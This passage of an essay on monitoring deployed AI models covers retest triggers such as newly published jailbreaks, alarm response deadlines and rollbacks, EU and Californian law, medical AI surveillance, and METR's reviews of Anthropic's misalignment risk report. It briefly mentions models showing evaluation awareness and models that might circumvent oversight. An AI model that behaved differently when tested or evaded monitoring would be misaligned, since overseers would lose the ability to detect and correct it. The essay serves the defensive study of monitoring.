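Rao and colleagues list the right frequency of monitoring as an open question, along with whether the calendar or particular events should decide it. A sensible programme would use both. These events seem important enough to justify an unscheduled test:

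- **New weights, system prompt, filter or reasoning default:** run the full battery before release, and again on the live system.
- **New server software or hardware:** run a short battery on each group of servers affected.
- **An alarm from a cheap change detector:** run a short battery, then the full one if the change persists.
- **A jump in complaints, or one confirmed serious failure:** write new probes based on the reported conversations.
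- **A newly published jailbreak:** add it to the existing probes and run them on the current model.
- **A new tool or feature:** write new tests for it before release.

Schedules and triggers don't help with a part of the system that nobody tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. If a classifier stops checking some of the traffic altogether, sending ten dangerous test requests a day by the affected route would reveal the problem almost immediately, for a few dollars a month.

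The time people take to respond to an alarm can matter more than the time testing takes to raise it. With the large regression, each day of discussion results in about 3,600 more unsafe answers, twice the number that the regression caused before the daily tests detected it.

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a time limit for responding to alarms during its own training runs and evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty is therefore enough to pause a run, whereas OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update despite its expert testers' doubts.

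A similar rule could work for deployed models if the deadline depended on the size of the apparent regression. A team could confirm a ten-point rise within minutes, using about 55 fresh probes. Confirming a rise of 0.3 points takes about 42,000 fresh probes, but waiting a week for them allows only about 750 extra unsafe answers.

While the fresh probes run, the team should have the grader rescore some old answers and check for changes in the testing software. The team should also stop giving the new version to more users. If the team confirms the large rise, or can't explain it by the deadline, the operator should go back to the previous version.

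A rollback helps only if the previous version was safer, and it may not have been. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the earlier version was also sycophantic. An operator should keep available at least one version that has passed the full test battery. If that is impossible, the operator can tighten its filters, send sensitive conversations to another model or switch off the affected feature.

Someone also needs the authority to order these steps. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues who could act if monitoring found something, and another said the plan for handling an anomaly was unclear. Before the first alarm, a company should decide who can act, what the plan is, and what size of regression requires a rollback.

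### What the law requires

Laws increasingly require companies to monitor their AI systems, but the main American and European texts don't specify how small a regression the monitoring must detect.

NIST's report describes the obstacles to monitoring, but it sets no standard and creates no duties. Rao and colleagues based it on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted companies to establish "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, but the report gives no numbers for them. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

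Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The monitoring has to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves the provider to choose the sample size and frequency. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it.

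The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Separate rules for *general-purpose* models, including those behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The EU's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to monitor those models after release and report serious incidents. The code calls for rigorous evaluation but does not specify how small a regression the evaluations must be able to detect.

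California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. A small change to a system prompt might not count as a substantial modification, even if it made the model much less safe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used inside the company that might circumvent oversight.

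These laws also do little to reward fast detection. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadlines also depend on when the company learns of an incident. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

A company that sends 100 probes a month and one that sends 40,000 can both truthfully say that they monitor their models. If the failure rate starts at 5%, the first would reliably detect only rises of about seven percentage points or more, while the second would detect rises as small as 0.31 percentage points. Regulators could make this difference visible without choosing a threshold by requiring each company to publish its minimum detectable regression and typical detection delay for each major risk.

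### What medical AI shows about written duties

Medicine has a longer history of monitoring products after sale, but it has not solved this problem either. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that monitoring should use tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks.

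They distinguish two easily confused kinds of test. *Deviation testing* checks whether a tool performs differently from before, and *specification testing* checks whether it meets a required standard. If the standard is finding 90% of tumours, a scanner that drops from 95% to 92% has deviated but still meets it, while one that has always found 85% fails it without deviating. A chatbot's operator also needs both tests, since most methods for detecting regressions would not flag a model that was unsafe from the start.

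Dolin and colleagues also emphasise the shortage of labelled cases. If a tool's cancer detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, a hospital needs about 200 confirmed cancers from before the change and 200 from after it to detect the fall reliably. If 1% of patients have cancer, that means following about 20,000 patients in each period, and some diagnoses may take months to confirm. Chatbot operators can get labels much faster by sending probes, but for many real conversations they will never learn whether an answer led to harm.

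Identifying which patients a decline affects is another open problem in their work, since an overall average can hide a failure in one hospital.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

An outside reviewer can check whether a company's monitoring would find the risks the company claims to rule out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

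In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

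A finding of low risk, like a clean result from a small test battery, is weak evidence of safety if a more dangerous model would probably have produced it too. The report lists part of this problem among its limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments before publication didn't change the conclusions.

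METR had much more access for its next review, which examined the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use as a warning if a company and its reviewer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

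Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded in November to METR's related report on the pace of the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised new steps to strengthen safety and security. This did not address the specific doubts about monitoring raised in October. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.
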